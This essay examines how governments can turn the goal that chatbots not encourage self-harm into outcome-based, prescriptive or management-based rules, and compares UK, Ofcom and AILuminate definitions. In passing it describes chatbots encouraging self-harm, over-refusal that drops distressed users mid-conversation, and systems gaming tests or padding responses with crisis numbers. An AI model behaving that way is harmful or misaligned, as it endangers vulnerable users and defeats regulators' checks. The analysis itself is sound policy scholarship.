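# Outcome-based and prescriptive regulation of AI behaviour: how a government can specify a goal such as not encouraging self-harm

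## What outcome-based and prescriptive rules are

In outcome-based regulation, a government states a result that a firm must achieve or avoid and leaves the method to the firm. In prescriptive regulation, the government specifies the measures a firm must take, and the firm complies by taking them, whatever the result. A limit on a factory's emissions is the standard example of an outcome-based rule, and an order to fit a particular filter is the prescriptive equivalent. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) traces rules about results back to the Code of Hammurabi and notes that a Clinton-era executive order directs US federal agencies to specify performance objectives wherever feasible.

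Legislators now face the same choice over AI chatbots. US state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent testing of AI systems, says in *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots* that these bills were partly prompted by cases such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm. A legislature can turn the single goal that a chatbot should not encourage self-harm into several quite different legal duties.

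### Four ways to write one goal

Any of the following could be the rule (the figure is only for illustration):

- When a user's message contains a word on an official list, the chatbot must display the number of a crisis line.
- Responses that encourage self-harm must occur in fewer than one in 10,000 test conversations.
- The company must assess the risk that its chatbot encourages self-harm, take steps to reduce that risk, and document both.
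- The product must be safe for children.

The crisis-line rule is prescriptive, because it states the measure a firm must take. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter from a report on safety rules for dangerous industries, gives older examples, such as requirements to install a particular type of valve or inspect equipment at set intervals. Such rules are easy to check. An inspector can see whether the crisis-line number appeared, for instance. Their weakness is that the measure may not address the concern behind it. If the rule relies on a list of words, it can miss a user who expresses despair in other words, and it can be triggered by a student's essay about a novel. A California bill, AB 1988, deals with this by defining a crisis expression "through contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone", according to a California Assembly analysis.

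The rule about one conversation in 10,000 is outcome-based, a type that regulators also call a performance standard. The operator (the person or company that makes the chatbot available to users) may retrain the model, filter its answers, hand the conversation to a human, or use a method that no legislator has thought of. Compliance depends on the violation rate, which is the share of conversations (or of users) in which the system does what the rule forbids. The drawback of this freedom is that someone has to decide which responses count as encouragement and then find out how often they occur.

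The duty to assess, reduce and document the risk is management-based. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe this as a third type of instrument, which requires firms to do their own planning and internal rule-making but specifies neither technologies nor results. Governments have used it widely for food safety and chemical plants. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, put almost every approach to AI regulation up to that time, mandatory or voluntary, in this category. A company can carry out all the required planning and still run a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The National Academies add that management-based rules are prescriptive in the ordinary sense, since the government dictates how firms manage themselves.

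"Safe for children" is a broad principle, a rule that names a value and little else. The closest equivalent in older US law is the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Proposals for a chatbot duty of care also rely on a broad principle. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* explains that such a duty rests on reasonableness, so a court compares what the company did with what a reasonable person would have done.

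Statutes usually combine both types of rule. According to a California Assembly analysis of a later bill, the state's existing law on companion chatbots (conversational systems able to sustain a human-like relationship with a user) requires a protocol for preventing self-harm content and specifies one element of it, a referral to crisis services.

### Method or result, precise or vague

Much writing on regulation confuses two separate questions: whether a rule governs the method or the result, and whether its wording is precise or vague. The labels add to the confusion. The National Academies complain that people use "prescriptive" and "performance-based" inconsistently and misleadingly, and some professionals apply "performance-based" to management-based rules.

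*Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a study for the UK government, shows how easily the two questions merge. Decker allows that goals can be more or less specific, but his summary describes goals-based rules as generally imprecise and rules-based ones as specific prescriptions for behaviour. He contrasts a speed limit of 70 miles per hour with a duty to drive no faster than is prudent. These rules differ in precision, but both govern how a person drives, and neither states a result, such as causing no collision.

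The same thing happens in AI policy. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) place principles and rules on a single spectrum of specificity. One of their principles is that AI systems should be safe and secure. One of their rules is that developers must fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgments of answers steer the model. The rule is more precise than the principle, but it also specifies a method instead of a result. A policymaker who wants precision can still specify a result.

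Coglianese and colleagues point out that a railway regulator can require that vegetation beside the track does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, or can require that it stays at least three feet away. Both rules are performance standards, one loosely specified and the other tightly, because the railway can choose whether to mow, spray or pave. Hadfield and Clark make a similar distinction for AI, where a government could set an outcome as a principle, such as a "reasonably low incidence" of accidents in self-driving cars, or as a metric, such as the frequency of illegal content online.

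Applied to self-harm, the two questions give four kinds of rule:

| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive (method) | Show a crisis line number whenever a message contains a listed word | Take appropriate steps to direct distressed users to help |
| Outcome-based (result) | Keep encouraging responses below one in 10,000 test conversations | Avoid "material encouragement" of self-harm |

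Management-based rules belong in the upper row, and they too can be precise (file a risk assessment every January in a set format) or vague (manage the risk responsibly). "Safe for children" belongs at the lower right and covers much more than self-harm.

In actual disputes, it matters to separate how precise a rule is from whether it governs results or methods. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*, comments from a US think tank, objects to undefined terms that courts would have to settle as matters of tone, context and intent. It proposes "objective, and testable requirements" on product features and safeguards. But regulating methods instead of results is only one way to fix vagueness. A rule with a stated violation rate and a careful definition of encouragement would also be testable, though somebody would still have to read and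 judge the conversations.

The line between method and result is not always sharp. The Mercatus Center cites a 1988 US case, *Wood v. General Motors*, for the observation that a rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark hardly differs from a rule that vehicles must have lights. It replies that technology may at some point offer a cheaper way to see. The US Office of Management and Budget, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, takes a firmer view. It says it is "misleading and inappropriate" to call a rule a performance standard when there is only one feasible way to meet it. If a government set a maximum violation rate so low that only one commercial filter could achieve it, the rule would amount to an order to buy that filter.

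### Three meanings of "outcome"

Even when a rule is clearly about results, "outcome" can mean three things. It can mean how many people in the population harm themselves, and whether chatbots raise that number. It can mean whether a particular user comes to harm through talking to a chatbot. Or it can mean the words the chatbot produces.

One California bill addresses effects on users. It defines "covered harm" as certain harms "proximately caused by the use of a companion chatbot", according to a California Assembly analysis, including reasonably foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm to a child. A rule about a chatbot's output is further removed from the harm people ultimately worry about. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) lists this distance between the required outcome and the regulatory goal as one of the main ways in which performance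 standards differ. In water law, for example, a limit on a factory's discharge and a standard for the river are both rules about results, but the public's ultimate goal is a clean river. The National Academies call rules "outcome-based" only if they target the ultimate problem, and call the narrower kind "output-based".

In AI policy, most rules and proposals called "outcome-based" depart from that usage and regulate output. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a scheme in which the government sets "outcome-based safety standards" and licensed private bodies verify whether AI systems meet them. These bodies check the system, not what happened to its users. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) similarly proposes that a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure by the system over a defined range of inputs, and that a statistical test show whether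 the system stays within it. The EU's AI Act is even further from regulating outcomes. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it approaches performance through proxies such as accuracy, robustness and consistency, and does not explicitly require an AI agent to behave as people expect.

Rules that target a chatbot's output have advantages over rules that target injuries. The operator has more control over the output than over what happens afterwards. A tester can generate thousands of conversations before the product is released, whereas a penalty for injuries applies only after someone has been hurt. Because self-harm has many causes, an investigator who finds an injured user must still show that the chatbot contributed. Penalties after the event also do not always deter firms. The National Academies note that firms may underestimate their liability because they expect no incident, or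 because bankruptcy limits what they would have to pay.

By regulating outputs, the legislature gives up the direct link to harm. An output rule depends on the assumption that fewer encouraging responses will mean fewer injuries, and a firm can comply even if that assumption is wrong. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar who wrote much of this literature, gives an example in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). US regulators required child-resistant containers for medicines, and manufacturers met the standard. But adults also found the containers hard to open, and many left their aspirin open, which increased the risk of poisoning children. Regulators took years to write a standard that also covered adult access.

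Similarly, a chatbot operator could bring its violation rate close to zero by ending every conversation in which a user mentions self-harm. People in distress would then lose the conversation just when they asked for help. This is an extreme form of over-refusal, in which an overly cautious system withholds harmless or helpful answers. Other harms would not show up in the violation rate. Fathom's essay on companion chatbots separates acute failures from harms that come from a product's design. A chatbot that slowly draws a lonely user away from friends might never produce a sentence that a tester would mark as encouraging self-harm.

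The trade-off still seems fair for self-harm, because encouraging it is objectionable in itself, not only because it predicts injury. A parent who read such a response would want it stopped whether or not it led to injury. The case for regulating output is weaker when the words are individually harmless and only their effect is bad.

### Chatbots as things to regulate

Most current chatbots run on large language models. *The Dark Side of AI*, an overview by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes these as statistical models for predicting the next word or phrase from the context. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as instructions. Hadfield and Clark see the gap between what designers intend and how such systems can behave as the central difficulty of AI governance, a gap that widens because people use general-purpose systems in ways their designers never contemplated. A regulator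 therefore cannot infer from the design what a chatbot will say to a fifteen-year-old.

The same question can also produce different answers on different runs, because the software usually picks each next word partly at random from the likely candidates, so one good answer proves little. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models shifted between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent after minor wording changes that kept the meaning the same. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had acknowledged in response to a lawsuit that safety features can degrade over long conversations. It also reported that most experts thought it unlikely that unwanted behaviour would ever disappear entirely. If they are right, a rule that demanded zero violations would outlaw every chatbot, which is the main reason for judging chatbots by how often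 they break the rule.

*How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, stresses that developers modify their models repeatedly. A test result applies only to the version tested, which the operator may have replaced a month later.

Finally, the operator may not be the company that built the model. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a supply chain in which a developer trains a model, one or more "deployers" adapt it for a particular purpose, and users put it to work. Developers know their models' limitations but not how others will use the models. Deployers customise the model for the settings where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable, and commercial confidentiality may prevent them from learning of a risk. A small firm that offers a companion chatbot built on another company's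 model can easily display a crisis line number, but it may therefore have to answer for a violation rate that it can only partly influence.

### From a goal to an enforceable requirement

Before a government can penalise a company whose chatbot encourages self-harm, the legislature has to decide whether to regulate the result, the method, or a mixture of both. If it chooses the result, someone must write an operational definition of encouragement that is precise enough for different people judging the same conversation to reach the same verdict. Qualifiers such as "material", "reasonably foreseeable" or "reasonable measures" then set how strict the duty is, and codes of practice and technical standards fill in what the statute leaves open.

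Once the duty is settled, testers can measure how often a system violates it. A regulator still has to set an acceptance limit, the highest violation rate at which a system passes, and the operator has to show that its system does not exceed it. Levy and Perl find that no major framework for AI specifies acceptable risk in measurable terms. Auditors or independent verification organizations (private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems) check the operator's evidence. Finally, in enforcement, a court may have to decide whether the operator had fair notice of what the law required, whether free-speech law protects the chatbot's words, and whether the chatbot caused the harm.

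## When it is better to specify the result than the method

Part of this choice is about cost, and in particular about who works out the details of a duty and when. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, set out an influential way to compare the costs. In his vocabulary, lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards. Decker's speed limit is a rule in this sense, and his duty to drive prudently is a standard. (A performance standard can be either.)

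A rule costs more to write than a standard, because the lawmaker has to study the conduct in advance and decide what to allow. But a standard costs more to apply, because every firm has to work out, often with a lawyer, what the words mean for its own product, and a court has to do the same for each case that reaches it. The government pays to write the law once, while firms and courts pay each time they apply it, so a standard is cheaper overall only when there are few cases.

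Suppose a legislature is choosing between a detailed rule defining what counts as encouraging self-harm and a broad duty not to encourage it. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Detailed rule | Broad standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to write | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of each application | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Total after 50 applications | $2,050,000 | $700,000 |
| Total after 200 applications | $2,200,000 | $2,200,000 |
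| Total after 1,000 applications | $3,000,000 | $10,200,000 |

The rule costs $1.8 million more to write but saves $9,000 each time it is applied, so it breaks even at 1,800,000 ÷ 9,000 = 200 applications. Applications include lawsuits and operators' checks on whether new versions of their chatbots comply. If 50 operators each release four versions a year, they reach 200 applications in the first year.

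This favours working out the details in advance, but only while the details stay valid. If chatbots changed so fast that the legislature had to rewrite the rule every year at full price, regulating for two years would cost $4.4 million under the rule and $4.2 million under the standard. The advantage also depends on cases resembling one another. Decker explains that analysing rare or highly varied conduct in advance is a poor investment, because most of the situations the lawmaker studies will never arise.

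In 1995 Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a duty to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" way, and kept that wording for three years. According to a study by King and Sunstein (1999) that Decker summarises, local people drove much as before, but tourists drove faster, drivers and police had more roadside confrontations, and contested cases accumulated in the courts. Kaplow's model predicts that a standard will be expensive where cases are frequent and similar, as speeding cases are.

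The model assumes that the lawmaker and the court would eventually settle on the same content. It does not determine whether that content should concern methods or results. An order to display a crisis line and a limit of one response encouraging self-harm per 10,000 conversations are both rules in Kaplow's sense. To choose between them, a legislature needs to know whether its regulator can assess results.

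### What a regulator needs

Summarising a workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies, Coglianese and colleagues write that performance standards depend on an agency's ability to specify, measure and monitor performance. Cary Coglianese later applied the same test to AI in The Regulatory Review, writing that the regulator must be able to describe the outcome in a clear, monitorable way and have the capacity to monitor it.

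An outcome-based rule is safest where the regulator can detect a failure and respond before the harm is grave. The workshop participants advised regulators to consider the consequences of a mistake, and suggested that design standards, their term for prescriptive rules, might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology works well. Decker reports a related argument from the legal economist Steven Shavell that a government may have to prohibit dangerous conduct in advance if later penalties would not deter it.

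The goal of not encouraging self-harm is fairly clear. Voluntary guidelines for AI call for systems to be "fair", "safe" or "explainable", and Coglianese objects that it is unclear whether regulators could turn such words into measurements. "Exactly how safe is safe enough?" he asks. Encouraging self-harm is a much narrower idea, and most people would agree about the plainest examples, though they would disagree about others, such as a bleak short story that the user requested.

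Setting a numerical limit is harder. Coglianese and colleagues point out that to choose the best limit on emissions, a regulator has to understand the dose-response relationship, which is how harm to health changes with exposure. Regulators often understand it poorly. For chatbots, they would need to know how much an encouraging response raises the chance of injury, and for which users. Without that knowledge, a regulator can't derive a limit of one in 10,000 from the number of injuries it would prevent, and has to judge what the public should tolerate.

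How easily the regulator can observe the outcome depends on which outcome it picks. Coglianese and colleagues contrast smokestack emissions, which an agency can sometimes monitor continuously, with rare catastrophes such as a nuclear accident, for which it has to rely on predictions. Injuries to chatbot users are more like the accidents, but the chatbot's responses are more like emissions, because testers can sample them at will and an operator that stores conversations has a record of the responses real users received.

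Test conversations, however, can only predict how an AI will behave with real users. Fire safety engineers face a similar difficulty when they assess buildings against hypothetical fires. According to Decker, they can simulate how a fire starts and spreads, but they struggle to allow for how people will react. Testers who imitate distressed users also have to guess how real people would behave. One workshop participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its models and data so that its approach appears to work. A firm can also cheat deliberately, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by examining real conversations, but this would reduce users' privacy.

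Monitoring also takes skilled staff. Inspectors who are used to checklists find it hard to judge a firm's performance, and some participants thought regulators might need a generation to adjust. Another participant feared that an agency monitoring every firm's results would end up "essentially running everything again". Some proposals for AI would pass this work to licensed private regulators.

Timing is the weakest point of the self-harm objective, because a popular chatbot can do a lot of harm before the regulator notices a problem, even if the rule covers responses rather than injuries. A chatbot that held a million conversations about self-harm each month and encouraged it in one in 10,000 would do so 100 times a month. If an update raised the rate tenfold, a regulator that reviewed results every three months might find out only after 3,000 such conversations. Some of those users would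 be in crisis, and fining the company later would not help any who had died.

This is a good reason to keep some prescriptive rules alongside the outcome. Decker finds that some regulators rely mainly on prescriptive rules where hazards are manifest, risks are high or the public is especially concerned, and self-harm among children meets at least the last of these conditions. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Railroad Administration, which requires train cars to have parts designed to absorb some of the impact of a crash, and also sets how much impact those parts must absorb in crash tests. A chatbot law could similarly require a referral to a crisis line and limit how often responses encourage self-harm.

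Another hybrid is an equivalency clause, which lets a firm replace a prescribed measure with another method if it can show that the method works as well. For example, an operator might replace the standard crisis message with a handover to a trained counsellor. It would have to provide evidence that users were at least as safe, so the regulator would still need a way to measure results, but only for firms that chose an alternative.

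### The argument from AI's variety

The usual case for regulating AI by outcome is that a regulator rarely knows enough about which methods work to prescribe one. Coglianese and Crum (2025) explain why in *Regulating Multifunctionality*. People use the same general-purpose model to draft emails, invent recipes and form digital friendships. Models also differ in design, training and data, and a small change in any of these can have unforeseen consequences. Firms are usually better placed than an agency to understand how people use their products and what can go wrong.

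A required method can fail even when it looks obviously right. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum describe a ban on using racial variables in AI systems. A model could still discriminate through zip codes or other data that correlate with race, and the ban might even prevent developers from finding and correcting the problem. A rule against discriminatory results would apply whatever variables the model used. Decker writes that goals also tend to outlast detailed rules when technology changes quickly.

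Coglianese and Crum accept that prescriptive rules suit general-purpose AI badly, but they argue that AI is too varied for performance standards to be the answer either. A regulator can set a performance standard only for a problem it has identified. They imagine a restaurant that uses a general-purpose model to take orders and relay them to the kitchen. A standard for accurate orders would not be hard to write. But the restaurant might then let the model answer questions about allergens, where a mistake could kill someone, or chat with customers, whom it could offend. The standard for orders would cover neither problem. Even when the regulator has foreseen a problem, it needs a way to test compliance. They conclude that performance standards may be infeasible in many cases, if not most.

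Coglianese and Crum argue that a binding principle too vague to measure works much like liability after the event. If a legislature tries to cover everything with a very broad outcome, such as a duty to be safe, a firm learns whether it complied only once something has gone wrong and a court or regulator has examined it.

That leaves management-based rules, which they consider "arguably the only regulatory strategy equipped to handle" such variety. They compare these rules to a leash, which allows movement but needs someone to hold it, whereas a guardrail is fixed along a road that the regulator has mapped in advance. Under management-based rules, each developer would set its own performance standards and revise its risk plan as new problems appeared, while auditors or officials checked the plan and whether the firm followed it.

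Some evidence supports management-based rules. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found toxic air pollution was lower in US states that required companies to plan for pollution prevention, and that foodborne illnesses fell after food safety planning became mandatory. In The Regulatory Review, though, Coglianese concedes that the long-term evidence is less clear, and that a firm's risk management can become rote paperwork.

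### One behaviour or all of AI

This argument is convincing against a performance standard for AI in general, but much less so against a standard for a single behaviour. A regulator that wants chatbots not to encourage self-harm does not need to foresee everything people will do with a language model. It has already identified the problem, which is recognisably the same in a homework helper, a companion app and a video game. Testers would need different conversations for each product, but would look for the same behaviour in all of them.

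Coglianese and Crum accept that performance standards could work for known and well-defined problems in specific applications, even when the underlying model is general-purpose. In their article on leashes, they also say it would be reasonable to expect AI-assisted brakes to pass the same test as any other brakes. They use self-harm as an example of a well-specified risk. If a user asks a chatbot for instructions for self-harm, they write, a regulation might conceivably require a set response, such as information about a crisis hotline.

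A required hotline message is a prescriptive rule, and it shows that AI's variety does not rule out a specific requirement for a specific risk. But a request for instructions is easier to recognise than encouragement, which can build up over a long conversation. Whether an outcome-based requirement would work depends on how reliably people can identify encouragement.

A government could regulate only a few AI behaviours this way. Coglianese and Crum mention an MIT repository that lists over 1,000 AI risks, and no legislature could define, test and enforce a separate objective for each. The government would have to choose behaviours that are both serious and well-defined, and rely on management-based rules for the rest. Coglianese and Crum's approach allows for that combination.

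If a government uses only a management-based rule, however, the firm decides how often its chatbot may fail. That may be unavoidable for most of the 1,000 risks. But a government has good reason to set the limit itself for encouragement of self-harm, because the harm is grave and a firm that earns money from long conversations does not bear most of that harm when a conversation goes wrong.

### When to move from principles to specific rules

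For the most capable general-purpose AI systems, Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin with high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. They think the requirements should probably become more specific over time, though some could be specific rules from the beginning, and the right level of detail will vary from one requirement to another.

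This order fits Kaplow's model. A broad standard takes little work while there are few cases and the lawmaker doesn't know much about them. As cases accumulate, a detailed rule becomes easier to write and more worth the effort.

The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues set out explicitly:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
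- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

They say that a reader who disputes these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules.

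For self-harm, at least two of them are doubtful. Legislators already know which behaviour worries them, even if they do not know how best to prevent it. A large developer may cope with an uncertain duty, but many operators of companion chatbots are small. Decker's account of British workplace safety law, which relies mostly on broad goals, suggests how such a duty could affect them. By one estimate, small firms spent almost six times as much per employee on risk assessments as large organisations did. Some also paid consultants for advice that went beyond what the law required and did little or nothing for safety.

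The assumptions about immature safety practices and regulators' limited expertise are more plausible, and they are mainly reasons not to prescribe methods. Together, these points suggest that a government should make its rules specific about the result before the method. It could begin with a plain duty not to encourage self-harm, then add a definition and later a maximum violation rate, without ever telling operators how to train their models.

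### The record in other industries

Decker's review for the UK government, finished in 2015 and published in 2018, found that regulators rarely use purely goal-based or purely prescriptive regulation. They add guidance and safe harbours to goals, and exceptions to prescriptive rules. New Zealand's building law of the early 1990s came unusually close to regulating purely by goals, and it failed badly.

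Before 1991, New Zealand controlled building safety through codes so numerous and complex that inspectors chose which provisions to enforce. A 1986 review found that the codes were costly and left builders little room to use cheaper alternatives. The 1991 Act instead set broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety and the environment, with sub-objectives such as preventing injuries and property damage. A local authority or a private certifier could certify that a builder had complied.

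Buildings began to leak around the mid-1990s. Moisture weakened decking, joints and railings, and in the worst cases put part or all of a building at risk of collapse. Decker cites an estimate of 42,000 affected homes and a cost of $11.3 billion (presumably New Zealand dollars).

A government review in 2002 found that the performance objectives were incomplete and lacked detail, the certification system was inadequate, and inspections by local authorities and private certifiers were deficient. Another review a year later concluded that builders had used their freedom to adopt cheap, untested methods. The political scientist Peter May, whose work Decker summarises, described a "race to the bottom" in standards. He called private certifiers a weak link and found that local authorities often avoided strict enforcement to attract developers.

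New Zealand therefore met none of the conditions for regulating by result. The government had not stated the result in enough detail, the people meant to check it did so badly, and the damage became visible only after families had moved into the houses. A law that told operators only to avoid "material encouragement" of self-harm, with no definition and no test, would repeat the first mistake. However, a regulator can look for faults in a chatbot sooner than in a wall, which may look sound for years, because it can read the chatbot's responses on the day of release.

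It is uncertain how much of the damage came from the change in the law. During the same period, New Zealanders were also buying more condominiums and Mediterranean-style houses with plaster finishes. May concluded that the problems would have arisen under prescriptive codes too, but that someone would probably have caught them before they became a crisis. Two official reports acknowledged the new system's weaknesses but still advised against returning to heavily prescriptive codes.

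Nursing home regulation provides evidence for specifying results. In 1988 Australia moved to 31 broad outcome standards, one of which required a "homelike environment". At the time, most US states applied over a thousand rules to nursing homes. The criminologist John Braithwaite compared the two systems, and Decker reports that he judged the Australian one more effective. In Illinois, where inspectors counted the pictures on the walls, staff taped magazine pages above residents' beds before an inspection. Elsewhere, staff wheeled sleeping residents into activity rooms to record them as attending. A chatbot could similarly comply with a rule about crisis numbers by adding one after every sad message, whether or not it helped the user.

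The Australian standards were vague, which suggests that a regulator can sometimes manage without precise measurement. Staff could find out what residents considered homelike by talking to them. A chatbot regulator would find it harder to rely on such judgment, because it would be sampling from millions of conversations and comparing results across companies.

Most of the evidence comes from such cases. For their 2003 article, Coglianese and colleagues asked the workshop participants, searched the academic literature and wrote to an international mailing list, but found no systematic study comparing performance standards with other kinds of regulation. Several participants believed performance standards were preferable in the vast majority of situations, but acknowledged they had little evidence for this. A dozen years later, Decker still found little systematic research on how the two approaches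 perform.

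## Defining what counts as encouraging self-harm

A rule against encouraging self-harm has some easy cases. In July 2025 an English court sentenced a man who had used the messaging app Telegram to encourage a vulnerable woman to self-harm and attempt suicide. *A Legal First Under the Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Olliers, describes him as the first person in the country charged with the new offence of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm. A chatbot that sent such messages would break almost any such rule. Most responses a regulator has to judge are less direct, such as a sympathetic reply to someone who says life is hopeless, or advice to someone who already self-harms.

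Three existing definitions offer a starting point, though their authors had different purposes:

- The UK offence, in section 184 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, applies to people who encourage or assist others to harm themselves seriously.
- Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025), from the UK communications regulator, gives social media and search services examples of content they should and should not treat as harmful.
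- AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots from the nonprofit MLCommons, has a category for suicide and self-harm, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, set out along with instructions for judging responses.

### The parts of "encouragement"

Rules about self-harm tend to rely on a few verbs, such as "encourage", "promote", "facilitate" and "assist". The table lists seven things a chatbot might do and which of these verbs cover each one, on an ordinary reading.

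| What the chatbot does | Encourage | Promote | Facilitate | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges the user to self-harm, including by dares or pressure | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Endorses self-harm as a good or reasonable choice | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Romanticises it as beautiful, brave or inevitable | Arguably | Yes | No | No |
| Validates the user's stated wish to do it | Arguably | Arguably | No | No |
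| Gives practical help, such as instructions or planning | Arguably | No | Yes | Yes |
| Discourages the user from seeking help | Arguably | No | Yes | Arguably |
| Fails to respond to a crisis | No | No | Arguably | No |

Courts may read the words differently, and US courts have sometimes read "encourage" narrowly to protect free speech. In a passage about another crime, Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* draws much the same distinction between encouraging, which could mean urging someone to commit the crime, and assisting, which could mean giving substantive help.

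A ban only on "encouraging" self-harm would leave a gap, because a chatbot could supply instructions while advising the user not to follow them, and its operator could argue that it had encouraged nothing. Adding "facilitate" would close the gap. The word is broader than "assist" because it also covers removing obstacles, such as by persuading a teenager to hide a plan from her parents, the people most likely to stop her. But it might also cover an ordinary factual answer that somebody later misuses.

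Failing to respond to a crisis differs from the other six because the fault is what the chatbot left out. A grader (the person or AI model that decides whether a response breaks the definition) therefore needs a standard for what the chatbot should have written, which is a good reason to put this failure in a separate duty.

### What "self-harm" includes

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, distinguishes suicide from non-suicidal self-injury, which by definition involves no intention to die. People may injure themselves to relieve acute emotional pain, for example. Both often occur in the same people over time, and past self-injury is among the most reliable signs of future suicide risk. But the two can call for different help. Dialectical behavioural therapy, an established treatment, teaches people who self-injure other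 ways to cope, while someone with suicidal thoughts may need a more intensive written safety plan.

The UK offence covers only "serious" self-harm, which in most of the country means grievous bodily harm (really serious injury). Smaller acts count if they add up to that level of harm. Omissions can count too, which could include not eating, and Ofcom confirms that encouraging behaviour linked to eating disorders can be a crime. Encouraging suicide is covered by an older law, the Suicide Act 1961. A high threshold makes sense for a crime that carries up to five years in prison, but a chatbot regulator has no reason to tolerate encouragement of lesser injuries, particularly when the user is a child.

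AILuminate has no such threshold. Its category covers suicide, self-injury and disordered eating, and excludes risky activities not aimed at harm, such as smoking and extreme sports. Stamos (2026), in the Stanford lecture *Suicide and Self-Harm*, says that social media policies on self-harm usually leave out substance abuse as well. A rule needs some boundary of this kind, because without one a chatbot might break it by recommending a boxing club.

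A legislature also has to decide whether the definition covers encouraging suicidal thoughts as well as acts. The UK offence and AILuminate are both about acts, while Ofcom includes content that could persuade others to "contemplate" suicide. The wider version is better for chatbots, because a companion chatbot could convince a user that nobody would miss him and never mention an act. But it should apply only to persuasion, because a definition that also covered discussion of suicidal thoughts would discourage the conversations in which people ask for help.

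Regulators can still group these harms for other purposes. In December 2025, the government made the self-harm offence a priority offence under the Act. Ofcom's *New priority offences* (2026) then merged it with encouraging suicide, so platforms now give the two a single risk level. A grader would do better to record them separately, because a chatbot might handle one well and the other badly.

### How the three definitions differ

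| | UK offence | Ofcom | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | Encourage, assist | Encourage, promote, provide instructions for | Enable, encourage, endorse |
| Requires intention | Yes | No | No |
| Requires serious harm | Yes | No | No |
| What people judge | An act or a course of conduct | A piece of content in its context | One response to one prompt |

The *Online Safety Act 2023* makes it an offence to communicate something "capable of encouraging or assisting the serious self-harm of another person" with the intention of encouraging or assisting it. Threats and other pressure count as encouragement. A person can commit the offence even if nobody is harmed and they had no particular victim in mind. The "capable of" test would suit a chatbot regulator, because a grader could apply it to a response without having to find a user who was harmed.

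However, many remarks are "capable of" encouraging somebody, so the offence depends heavily on intention to separate crimes from clumsiness. This requirement is hard to apply to chatbots, because operators rarely want their users to hurt themselves and there is no settled way to decide what a language model intends. Social media companies have a related difficulty in judging the intent of human users. *The Bypass Strategy* (2024) argues that the Act and the guidance under it give platforms an incentive to write rules broader than the criminal law, so that they can avoid judging intent and possible defences.

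Dropping the intention requirement removes a protection for people who give legitimate help. When the House of Lords debated a replacement for the offence in March 2026, Lord Addington said that charities feared the law might apply to their advice. The minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that there were two safeguards: the person must intend to encourage or assist serious self-harm, and the act must be capable of doing so (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). She added that she knew of no case involving therapeutic support in which prosecutors had struggled to decide whether to prosecute. A chatbot rule without the intention requirement would keep only the second safeguard, so it would need explicit exceptions for supportive advice.

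The replacement is in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but the government had not brought it into force by August 2026. It excludes conduct that consists only of omissions. It also treats an act as "capable" if it would have been capable had the facts been as the person believed. A chatbot rule needs a similar provision because, when an adult tester poses as a distressed teenager, nobody is in danger, and an operator could argue that its chatbot's response was not capable of encouraging anyone. The definition should require graders to treat the test user as real.

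Ofcom's guidance is more detailed than the offence and does not require intention, but it defines "encourage" differently in different chapters. For suicide, content "encourages" if it could persuade others to consider suicide or make them more likely to attempt it, and this includes content that romanticises or normalises suicide. For self-injury, romanticising comes under "promotes" instead. For eating disorders, "encourage" means to recommend, advise, incite or induce. The suicide and self-injury definitions depend on the effect the content might have on a reader, while most of the eating disorder definition depends on what the content does. Graders can probably apply the eating disorder definition more consistently, because they can see whether content recommends something but have to guess its effect on a reader.

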